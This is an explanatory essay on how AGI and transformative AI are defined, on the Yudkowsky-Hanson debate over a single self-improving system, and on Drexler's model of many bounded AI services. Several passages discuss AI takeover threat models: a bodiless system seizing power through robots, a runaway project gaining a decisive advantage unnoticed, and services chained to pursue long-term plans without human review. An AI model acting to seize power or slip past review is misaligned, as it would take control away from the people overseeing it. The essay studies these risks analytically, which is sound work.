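The AI outperforms people at 60% of the tasks, but those tasks earn only 40% of the wages, so it meets OpenAI's definition only if one counts tasks rather than wages. The word "valuable" suggests that wages are closer to what OpenAI meant, but they are a rough guide to value because they leave out unpaid work, such as looking after a child or a sick parent.

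Whether physical work counts can also change the answer. The Charter does not exempt it, so the definition presumably includes plumbing and fruit-picking. Without the physical tasks, the AI in the example does 75% of the remaining tasks and accounts for about 55% of the remaining wages, and it passes on both counts.

The AI might not meet the Charter's definition for long. Suppose competition between AI suppliers cuts the price of office work from $20 an hour to $2, and the amount of work stays the same. The office tasks are now worth $120 and the expert tasks still $1,000, so the AI's share of non-physical work by value falls from 55% to 11%. The AI can still do everything it could before, but its share has fallen because AI made office work cheaper. To avoid this, a definition has to fix the date at which it counts jobs and wages, and the Charter gives no date.

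### Remote workers and a country of geniuses

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, avoided some of these ambiguities by describing a "drop-in remote worker" in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). This agent would join a company, learn how it operates, message colleagues, use the same software as they do, and be able to work independently for weeks to finish a project. By AGI he meant systems that could automate basically all cognitive jobs, or all jobs that can be done remotely. He thought the industry was on course for this by 2027, with large error bars.

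Aschenbrenner's definition is easier to meet than the Charter's because it leaves out physical work, but harder because it requires AI to do nearly all of the remaining jobs, not just most. The AI in the example would not meet his definition because it cannot do expert work. In a country where most people farm, build or cook for a living, a system could do every remote job and still do less than half of the work. That system would be an AGI by Aschenbrenner's definition but not on a literal reading of the Charter.

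Aschenbrenner was also more specific about autonomy. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago, has not read any of the company's documents and can't yet do much. In his view, a model also had to learn to use a computer as a person does and to keep working on one problem for a long time. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (tokens are the fragments of words that a model produces), so a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of thought and several million to months of work. However, the number of tokens measures only effort, since a model can produce a million without making progress. Judging whether it could replace the employee would require looking at the finished project.

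The phrase "drop-in" adds a prediction about adoption. Firms have to rebuild their procedures around a weaker model before they get much value from it. Aschenbrenner expected a drop-in remote worker to require far less rebuilding, so the economic value of AI might jump when one arrived. That seems plausible for a software company. But a hospital that is not allowed to show patients' records to outside software could not drop the worker in at all, however capable, so ease of adoption depends partly on the employer.

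Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets a much higher standard in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He avoids the term "AGI", which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, which could work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition unchanged in 2026.

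Amodei's definition specifies how many copies of the AI can run and how fast they work, which the Charter leaves out. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything, but was so expensive that only ten copies could run at once, would arguably satisfy the Charter. It would not be Amodei's "country of geniuses", and it would probably do much less for medicine.

The lack of a body may matter less than it seems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei considers the objection that such a system could not seize power without a body. He replies that it could take control of existing robots or speed up the design of new ones, and that people already get a great deal done through others they have never met. A developer can get a house built without visiting the site, but builders still do the physical work, so a definition that exempts physical work should not credit a system with work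 that people do under its direction.

### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was making the case for prioritising advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. To consider how large the effects might be at the extreme, he started from the most significant developments in history and asked whether AI could compare with them.

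He deliberately left the design of the system open. An AI might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that it greatly accelerated technology, while lacking many abilities that people have. A funder who looked out only for AGI or superintelligence would overlook such a system, even though it might bring different benefits and dangers. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. An important reason was that he saw many possible routes to it, some of which did not involve copying most of what a human brain does.

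Karnofsky conceded that this definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. An AI development counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world "and/or" over half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
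- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, is itself the main driver of such a transition.

The second condition, which concerns work, is more precise than the Charter OpenAI wrote two years later. It sets a date and a condition on cost, and when its two ways of counting disagree, either is enough. The AI in the example would therefore pass if every task in the table stood for a full-time job and it could work at human cost. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the simple one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other.

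In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser found that most people who met the definition misunderstood how large a change it requires, possibly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions, so an AI that mattered only as much as the personal computer would fall well short of the definition.

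### Grades of change and rates of growth

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted terms for smaller changes too. They argue that all transformative change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group, however motivated, has the knowledge and resources to undo it. For instance, nobody could now abolish electricity without disrupting hospitals and trade so badly that many people would die. They grade transformative changes by how extreme each change is and how much of life it affects.

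| Grade | Change required | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by talking to them, automated decision-making |
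| Radically transformative | The same breadth, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | One system or many that can do most economically relevant tasks |

The names are confusing because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the top grade, not the grade of the same name. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity could say that transformative AI is coming, and someone using Karnofsky's definition could deny it, even if they agree on the facts.

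The definition of the lowest grade also needs a minimum size of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as a design that is probably not the best but is now hard to replace. Its adoption was a practically irreversible change in one domain, but hardly anybody would call it transformative.

A growth rate gives a more precise threshold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a widespread rise in productivity as a sign of their middle grade, but they don't say how large the rise must be. Ajeya Cotra gives a number in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which Karnofsky recommends for its fuller definition. Growth in world output sped up about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. By analogy, Cotra thinks of transformative AI as software that would speed up growth tenfold again, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%,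 if people used it everywhere that was profitable. At 3% a year the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in less than three.

This version is attractive because statisticians already measure growth, but it misses some of the changes Karnofsky wanted to include. Nuclear weapons altered relations between the great powers without a comparable jump in output. A war fought with autonomous weapons could end an era and halve the world economy, which might well meet his third condition but would fail any test based on growth.

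### Automating science

Karnofsky later picked out scientific and technological work as especially important. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), he coined the name PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to describe AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

PASTA can be one system or a collection, and Karnofsky did not expect a single project to build it deliberately. Companies might train some systems to write papers, others to criticise designs or judge whether an idea is original, and "manager" systems to divide up the work. Each could be sold as a separate product. Together, they might eventually do all the research work that used to need a person.

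Karnofsky singled out research because automating it could create a feedback loop. New ideas come from human minds, whose number grows slowly. If AI systems could do the research, engineers could copy them, and the copies could look for cheaper ways to make more copies. More systems would produce more ideas, which would lead to more systems. He concluded that AGI was not necessary for this century to be the most important in history, because something narrower, as PASTA might be, would be enough.

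Like the Charter's definition, PASTA defines AI by the work it does, but it counts only research. A laboratory could test a candidate system by giving it a research programme and recording each time a person had to step in, long before anyone saw an effect on the economy.

It is less clear how much narrower than AGI such a system would be. Research includes repairing instruments, recruiting patients for trials and persuading committees to fund it, and a system that could do all of this would already be very general. A shorter list of required activities would leave people to do the rest, and their speed might limit the whole loop.

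### AGI without transformation, and the reverse

AGI is defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by the change it causes, so neither logically guarantees the other.

AGI could exist without transforming much if it cost more than the people it would replace. It could also be cheap and still spread slowly. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. Even his country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to finish, and would sometimes lack the data to choose between theories. He expects intelligence to find ways round many of these obstacles over time, so on his view the gap between powerful AI and its largest effects would be a matter of years. Someone who thinks the obstacles are mostly political might expect the gap to be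 much longer.

AI could transform society without AGI if narrower systems are enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, and AI could form a cluster by itself, with separate systems for language, vision and robotics. This is weak evidence that narrower systems would be enough. OpenAI also predicts in its Charter that AI will have "broad societal impact" before AGI, although a broad impact may be far smaller than that of the industrial revolution.

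These relations depend on which definition of transformative AI is used. Suppose a system meets the Charter's definition, costs about as much as human workers, and can do most of the jobs that existed in 2016. It meets Karnofsky's detailed definition as soon as it exists, even if every government immediately bans it. On his simple definition, it would not be transformative until it had precipitated the transition. The claim that AGI would be transformative is therefore almost true by definition if we use his detailed definition, but a forecast if we use his simple one.

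### Knowing when it has happened

Effects on this scale may take decades to show. The industrial revolution in Britain ran from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, and nobody could have known from the early steam engines what would follow. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that productivity gains from widely useful technologies often arrive late, after many complementary inventions. Slow growth in the first ten years would therefore be poor evidence that an AI system was not transformative. A government that waited for the growth figures would also have no time left to prepare.

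Muehlhauser says the effects need not have arrived, as long as AI has more or less locked them in. This is closer to what a funder or a government needs to know. But calling an effect locked in requires predicting it, and people disagree about that prediction.

Hindsight may not settle the matter either. Karnofsky's first condition requires a technology that ends up "widely credited" as the most significant driver of the transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that scholars still do not widely agree on how much the steam engine by itself contributed to the Industrial Revolution, more than two centuries later. If AI arrived alongside very cheap energy, historians could argue about AI's contribution for just as long.

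An AI system's effects also depend on the society around it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance might permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, but that this depended more on politics than on technology.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to avoid both problems by grading AI on its *potential* for change. This allows a judgement in advance, but claims about potential are easy to make and hard to disprove. Cotra's condition that people use the software wherever it is profitable is stricter, and it excludes the effects of bans and slow adoption. Applying it still requires estimating how an economy would behave under conditions nobody has observed.

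Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages is the easiest of these to check early, because researchers can test whether a system does the work at a reasonable price. They would still need to forecast separately whether a transition would follow, since that depends as much on employers, governments and voters as on the system.

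## The view that one general system is the decisive step

Many people who expect a transition on this scale think that one kind of machine would set it off. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gives the classic argument. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

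Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that if this process of improvement was fast enough, the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. The big AI companies also describe general ability as the step that makes the others possible. Google DeepMind's founders said they meant to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that one generation of models might be building the next by itself within a year or two. These companies sell general models, so their statements are better evidence of their strategy than of whether that strategy is sound.

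"One general system" can include many copies of the same model. Amodei's "country of geniuses", for example, would contain millions. People who hold this view believe that general ability will come from a single trained model rather than from a group of systems that each lack it.

### Skills that share their parts

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he expected this in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that a human skill is the end product of many mental parts that pass information to one another, as on a production line. We would expect an economy that can make toasters to be able to make light bulbs too, because much of the same work goes into both. He accepted that a program like Deep Blue could win at chess in an inhuman, specialised way, but he doubted that anyone could build a machine that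 did biology research as well as people do without building something that could learn many other jobs.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of 100 jobs takes 100 units of training, and that 90 of those units go on things every job needs, such as reading, arithmetic and common sense. Training 100 separate systems would take 10,000 units. A single system would learn the common part only once, so it would need 90 + (100 × 10) = 1,090 units. Language models work roughly like this, since developers pretrain a model once and it then learns particular tasks with little further training.

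A developer can get the same saving by pretraining one model and turning copies of it into 100 specialised products. Transfer between skills is therefore a strong reason to share training, but a much weaker reason to expect one system to do all the work afterwards.

### New problems and long plans

A set of specialist systems can handle only the problems that people thought to build them for. When a new disease appears, there are no past cases to train on. Someone or something must also recognise that the problem is new and decide which specialists could help, and that takes broad knowledge. Legg and Hutter treated the ability to learn and adapt as implicit in their definition of intelligence, since an agent without it would fail in too many environments. Yudkowsky likewise thought intelligence is the ability to learn a great deal, rather than how much one already knows.

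Yudkowsky's main evidence was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. People can do science, which no chimpanzee can, and he attributed this to the design of the human brain. Hanson attributed it to culture. Language let people accumulate insights over thousands of generations, and he thought that a group with better brains, left in a forest without that inheritance, would still lose to modern society. On his account, people handle new problems mostly by using what others have found out. Yudkowsky later replied that people need their brains' architecture to absorb a culture. Both can be right, but if Hanson is, a machine's general ability depends heavily on access to human knowledge and less on some special design.

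Long tasks are also hard to divide among specialists because decisions in one part affect the others. In a drug trial, the choice of dose affects how many patients the hospital must recruit, what the factory has to make and what the regulator will ask. A system that holds the whole plan can detect when a change in one part causes a problem in another. With ten specialists, conflicts can arise between any of 45 pairs. If each hand-over preserves everything important 98% of the time, and nobody catches the errors, a project with 50 hand-overs has only about a 36% chance of finishing with nothing important lost.

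Yudkowsky thought that AI systems would have particular difficulty passing knowledge to one another. If two programs each saw an apple for the first time, they would form separate concepts of it, and whatever they later learned about apples would in effect be written in two different languages. He thought this would be a problem even if both ran the same source code.

Companies nevertheless build airliners, even though no employee understands the whole aircraft. They coordinate through drawings, contracts and meetings, so a single mind evidently doesn't have to hold the entire plan. But every engineer also has enough general understanding to see when an instruction makes no sense, so this is not quite an example of narrow specialists cooperating. AI agents can now write plans for each other in ordinary English, which removes part of the translation problem. A single model may also have to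 write plans for itself. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, so on a long project it would depend on written notes much as a team does.

### A machine that can extend itself

Good imagined a machine that was better than people at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. The argument would work equally well for a system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at poetry. Bostrom recognized this and suggested that a system skilled enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other abilities later. In that case, generality would result from the intelligence explosion and would not be needed to start it.

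Yudkowsky thought the two would arrive close together in practice. He expected the big jump when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook, and he guessed this would require a mind about as deep as a human's. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, disagrees. He argues that a collection of bounded services could automate AI research without any of them being a general agent.

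Self-improvement doesn't have to be explosive. Bostrom summed up the possibilities in a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the quantity and quality of the work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does all the work itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows.

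The system's share of the work also matters. If an AI supplies 1% of the effort behind its own improvement, doubling its ability adds 1% to the total, compared with 90% if it supplies 90%. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main driver of its improvement.

Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning because anyone can produce a curve that goes to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors speed each other up, and the usual result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Yudkowsky himself did not think mathematics could predict the course of an intelligence explosion, and kept to qualitative predictions.

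### What "The Bitter Lesson" supports

Supporters of a single general system often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while. But as computing got cheaper, methods that could use more of it, chiefly search and learning, overtook the hand-built ones. Sutton saw this happen in chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so developers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

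In Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", "general" describes the method, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Deep Blue, which won at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, could do nothing else. AlphaZero used one learning method for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. Sutton could therefore be completely right even if every AI system were narrow and had learned from its own data by the same method.

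Sutton's lesson supports building one general system only if a single network trained on everything does better than separate networks trained on their own subjects, for the same total amount of computing. Transfer between skills gives some reason to expect that, but only measurements can establish it. Sutton's history also doesn't show how far the lesson extends. The economist Brad DeLong likes the essay, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) he asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to hold, and what researchers should do about the others.

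### A basement or an economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to transform the economy. In debates on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, they argued mainly about whether one project could outpace all the others. Yudkowsky thought a small team could find some deep insights and build an AI that becomes able to improve itself and, within weeks or even hours, gets far ahead of anything else on Earth. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario. Hanson expected many AI systems and firms to trade knowledge and tools, so that the whole economy sped up together.

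*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which covers a later round of the same dispute, explains that a sudden jump in AI capability would come with little warning. Gradual progress would leave time to test weaker systems and bring in governments, but competition among many actors would decide the outcome.

Hanson's favourite comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart understood in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools, and his team demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. If any small group could have pulled far ahead through repeated self-improvement, it was surely his, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

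Hanson also calculated that for an AI to go from insignificance to taking over the world in about a week, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, its capability would have to grow by some twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that this mixed up several stages. He imagined some years of work to reach the critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. He said that even an explosion that took two years would prove his point. Hanson replied that if people could see the explosion after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI.

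By 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky had traced much of their disagreement to what intelligence is. Hanson compared it to what makes New York a good city, which is thousands of little things spread across the city. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. If Yudkowsky was right, a single team could build a much better intelligence. He estimated that about ten insights might be missing, perhaps only one or two of them important.

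### How the predictions turned out

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through the book for predictions that later events could test.

| Issue | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving learned content between AI systems | Very hard, even between similar systems | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Improvements to AI designs | Stay with the system that made them | Spread to competitors | Hanson |
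| Computing power | Matters less than algorithms; a 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind | Matters a great deal | Hanson |
| Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts | Hopeless | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| AI or emulations (scanned human brains run on computers) | AI first | Emulations slightly more likely to be first | Yudkowsky |
| Knowledge accumulated by people | A well-designed AI can skip much of it | Essential | Unclear |
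| Source of progress | A few deep insights | Many small improvements | Unclear |

Some readers of the assessment disputed its conclusion about learned content. They pointed out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, and that two language models cannot readily exchange what they know, except when one trains on the other's output. This is closer to what Yudkowsky described. But he also expected that design improvements would not spread between developers, and the evidence against this is much clearer. Nearly all language models use the same basic network design, the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it helps every developer who learns of it.

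Each man has claimed later evidence for his side. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at go in days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), written for MIRI, his research institute, took this as a sign that centuries of accumulated human skill count for little. It also noted that one laboratory with a fairly simple system had pulled well ahead of the field. Hanson thought this was very slight evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Language models fit Hanson's emphasis on inherited content better, because they learned from an enormous share of everything people have written, although nobody entered the facts by hand as the makers of Cyc did.

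Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, confirmed his view because such a simple design generalised so widely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction of that in the book, but his passage about biology research does predict breadth, and he deserves credit for it. He later conceded that he had been surprised by how fast these systems improved with more computing power, and that he could now imagine one reaching somewhat beyond human level without rewriting itself.

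Hanson has changed his view less. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he compared the basement scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot", in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critique, quotes a later restatement of his view. He expects a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. That growth would still be explosive by ordinary standards, but it would happen across the whole economy.

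So far, language models support Yudkowsky's view of how general ability arrives and Hanson's view of who gets it. A single model learns law, programming and chemistry together, and nobody has assembled comparable breadth from separately trained narrow programs. The companies that built these models are large and have huge computing budgets, and they sell access to the world and compete with rivals that use similar methods. So a single general system may well be the decisive technical step without giving any one project a decisive lead.

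### What would count against this view

Yudkowsky said his analysis ruled out some outcomes. In one, a large population of AI systems, each with good common sense only in its own field, could together do everything people do. In another, programmers pushed an AI steadily up to the level of a very clever person, and then somewhat beyond, without an intelligence explosion. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that programmers would bring an AI smoothly to average human ability while it understood little of its own workings, and he said this would count against him to some degree. Language models have developed in roughly that way, though they increasingly help with their own development.

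The argument based on transfer would weaken if systems trained from scratch on one subject kept matching general models at equal cost. The arguments based on new problems and long plans would weaken if teams of narrow systems handled unfamiliar, months-long projects without a person or a general model directing them. A team whose systems all ran on copies of one general model would not be a fair test, because each system would already have the general ability in dispute.

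Self-extension is harder to test before it happens. One commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that people who predict a runaway system sometimes assume it is already superintelligent to explain why its owners failed to notice it growing. The reply there is that developers already train models without knowing what they will be able to do, so a system would not need to be cunning to go unnoticed. Better measurement during training would weaken that reply. It would also count against the view if AI took over most AI research but progress barely sped up because every experiment still had to wait for computers. If rivals could copy each advance within weeks, even very fast progress would look more like the economy-wide growth Hanson expects than the single runaway project Yudkowsky describes.

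## The view that many specialised systems can together be general

Hanson expected machine intelligence to spread through an economy of many AI systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how such systems could be general as a group even if each had strict limits. Drexler offered this as an alternative to the usual picture of a superintelligent agent.

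Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). An AI service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and time. One example is a program that translates a French contract into English and then stops. Some services deliver their results to other software. In a self-driving car, one service might recognise objects, another plan the route and a third steer.

A long list of services would still not be general intelligence in Wang and Goertzel's sense, because it could not learn anything new. Drexler's solution is a service that develops new services. For example, an archive might want software to read one seventeenth-century clerk's handwriting when none exists. Development services would interpret the request, ask the archivist to clarify it, propose a design, and then build and test it. They might train a new system on sample pages, or combine an existing handwriting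 reader with a service that recognises old spellings. The resulting program would only read that clerk's handwriting.

Drexler argues that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In CAIS, the development process as a whole has that ability, so no single product needs it. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that "comprehensive" has the role in CAIS that "general" has in AGI. Much depends on the development service, which has to understand almost any request. Drexler thinks developers can divide that work among bounded services too, but his critics mostly doubt that the result would be competitive.

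### Learning and competence

Drexler thinks people expect a general agent partly because they treat learning and competence as the same thing. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, we would still see intelligence in her solutions.

People learn and work with the same brain, but AI developers can separate learning from working. A company can collect data from a million cars, train a better driving system at its own data centre and send the update to every car, so no car has to learn on the road. Developers can also keep a released version fixed while customers use it, so they have a stable system to test.

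This affects how we interpret GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories. If many customers want a skill, the developer can train and release a better model. That helps less with a job whose details are specific to one office. No developer will retrain a model because an accounts department has changed its filing system, so the deployed system would have to learn the change itself or rely on notes.

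Drexler's main example of a service is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them. But its task is still to turn one text into another. If developers train the system for quality and efficiency, any computing it spends on plans unrelated to translation is wasted. Drexler concludes that even superintelligent knowledge of the world need not lead a system to act strategically in it.

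The example shows that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow job, but it is less informative about broad jobs. A translator is finished once the whole text is translated, whereas someone running a company has to keep deciding which problems to work on.

### Automating AI research piece by piece

Good's intelligence explosion began with a machine that could design a better machine. Drexler thinks the same feedback could occur without any machine redesigning itself. His argument has three steps:

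1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The AI research tasks that machines cannot yet do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks, bit by bit.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler introduces as a hypothesis. Someone who thinks machines will never do certain human tasks can reject it, but anyone who expects AGI already accepts something very similar.

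However, the argument does not rule out a general agent arriving before anyone has automated the last few research tasks separately. Against this, Drexler adds that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and inventing training methods, and that none of them requires competence at everything. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs and training rules. People still had to define what the search covered, and Drexler expected progress to depend on human insight for some time.

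In this model, a better training method improves the chip-design service, better chips make training cheaper, and the whole technology speeds up in a loop that could run very fast. Drexler considers this a more direct route to an intelligence explosion than a self-improving agent, because an agent would need all the same research skills plus tight integration and the ability to act independently. He points out that drawing a boundary around a complicated system does not make its contents simpler. The process could produce AGI agents, but it would not need them.

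Karnofsky's PASTA involves a similar feedback loop. He left open whether one system or many would do the research, while Drexler argues for many.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Drexler predicts that high-level services will come before any powerful AGI agent, and that agents will then add little value. He also recommends that developers keep to services because they are easier to test, monitor and correct. Evidence against the prediction may not weaken the recommendation, and vice versa.

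If general agents arrived first, the prediction would be wrong, but services might still be safer, and developers could still choose to build them. Services might also arrive first for purely commercial reasons and turn out to be dangerous. Drexler warns that they could help criminals, make products more addictive and make dangerous agents easier to build.

Developers lose nothing by following the recommendation to build services if services work as well as a general agent. But if a general agent works much better, companies that stick to services will lose business to those that don't, and the recommendation would need to be backed by laws or agreements. Most of the early objections to CAIS were therefore about whether services could compete.

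### Would a single system do the work better?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed CAIS with Drexler at length and published a critique in January 2019. He found it plausible that services would replace people at most difficult cognitive jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought many complex tasks are hard to divide, and used his own critique as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing, and he found it hard to see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if a hundred services all needed those faculties, it might be more efficient to put them in one system.

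Ngo thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent.

Shah had a similar doubt, based on the record of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Engineers can divide a problem into steps and build a part for each, or they can train one network that learns its own steps from raw input to final output. The second approach, called end-to-end training, had overtaken structured designs in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured methods tend to be available sooner and need less computing. But he expected a single agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

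Drexler answers that whatever joins skills inside an agent should also be able to join separate services. That is probably true of some mechanisms. But the parts of one network can exchange millions of numbers whose meaning developed as the parts were trained together, while separate services usually exchange messages that people specified in advance. Drawings and a parts list can be enough for a design team, but Ngo's half-formed impression of a theory would be much harder to pass on.

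Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, was more sympathetic and compared services to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each is better at its job than any person. However, three questions puzzled him.

One objection concerned tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense gathered from thousands of unrelated subjects. Drexler accepts that some services will need such broad knowledge, and even the ability to learn as they work, but denies that this makes them agents. This preserves the definition of a service, but a service that can reason about any subject is no longer very specialised.

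Alexander also asked whether agents might be easier to train. Developers might put AI systems in a simulated world and keep the ones that do best, much as evolution produced people, and the winners might have drives of their own. Agents could then appear before equally capable services, perhaps without their makers noticing. He also wondered how far anyone can separate thinking from acting. A person working on a hard problem decides what to read, whom to ask and which part to tackle first. AI systems in 2019 managed without making many such decisions, but he was unsure whether that could continue.

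### Assembling an agent from services

Even if services come first, somebody could use them to make an agent. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would build an AGI from services, or use services to design one, as soon as this was possible. The timing matters to Drexler's case for safety because he hopes responsible people will have time to prepare defences after superintelligent services exist but before dangerous agents do.

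Wei Dai gave the example of a service that writes long-term plans. If asked for a plan to cure cancer, it might return one that would achieve the goal by terrible means. A person reading the plan would reject it. But someone in a hurry could skip this review and send the plan straight to other services to carry out. Together, the services would then pursue a goal over years, even though each still did only one bounded task.

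Shah replied that, on Drexler's view, a hastily built AGI would not be much more capable than the services already around it. Wei Dai answered that Drexler discusses special defences against AGI at length, which he would have no reason to do if that were his view. Shah thought a long-term planner was harder to build than other services, but granted that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

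Ngo expected commercial pressure to push the same way, because if a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the firm saves time by letting the AI decide. Drexler thinks this pressure is strong for tactical decisions, where speed matters, and weak for strategic ones, which people have time to review. That distinction seems reasonable for a decision like a merger, but it is less reassuring when thousands of small decisions, each made too fast for review, add up to a strategy.

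### After language models

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model that could write fluent paragraphs. In 2023 he reviewed the report section by section and thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected.

He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. Developers then made it cheaper and more reliable for particular jobs by training it further or giving it instructions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier.

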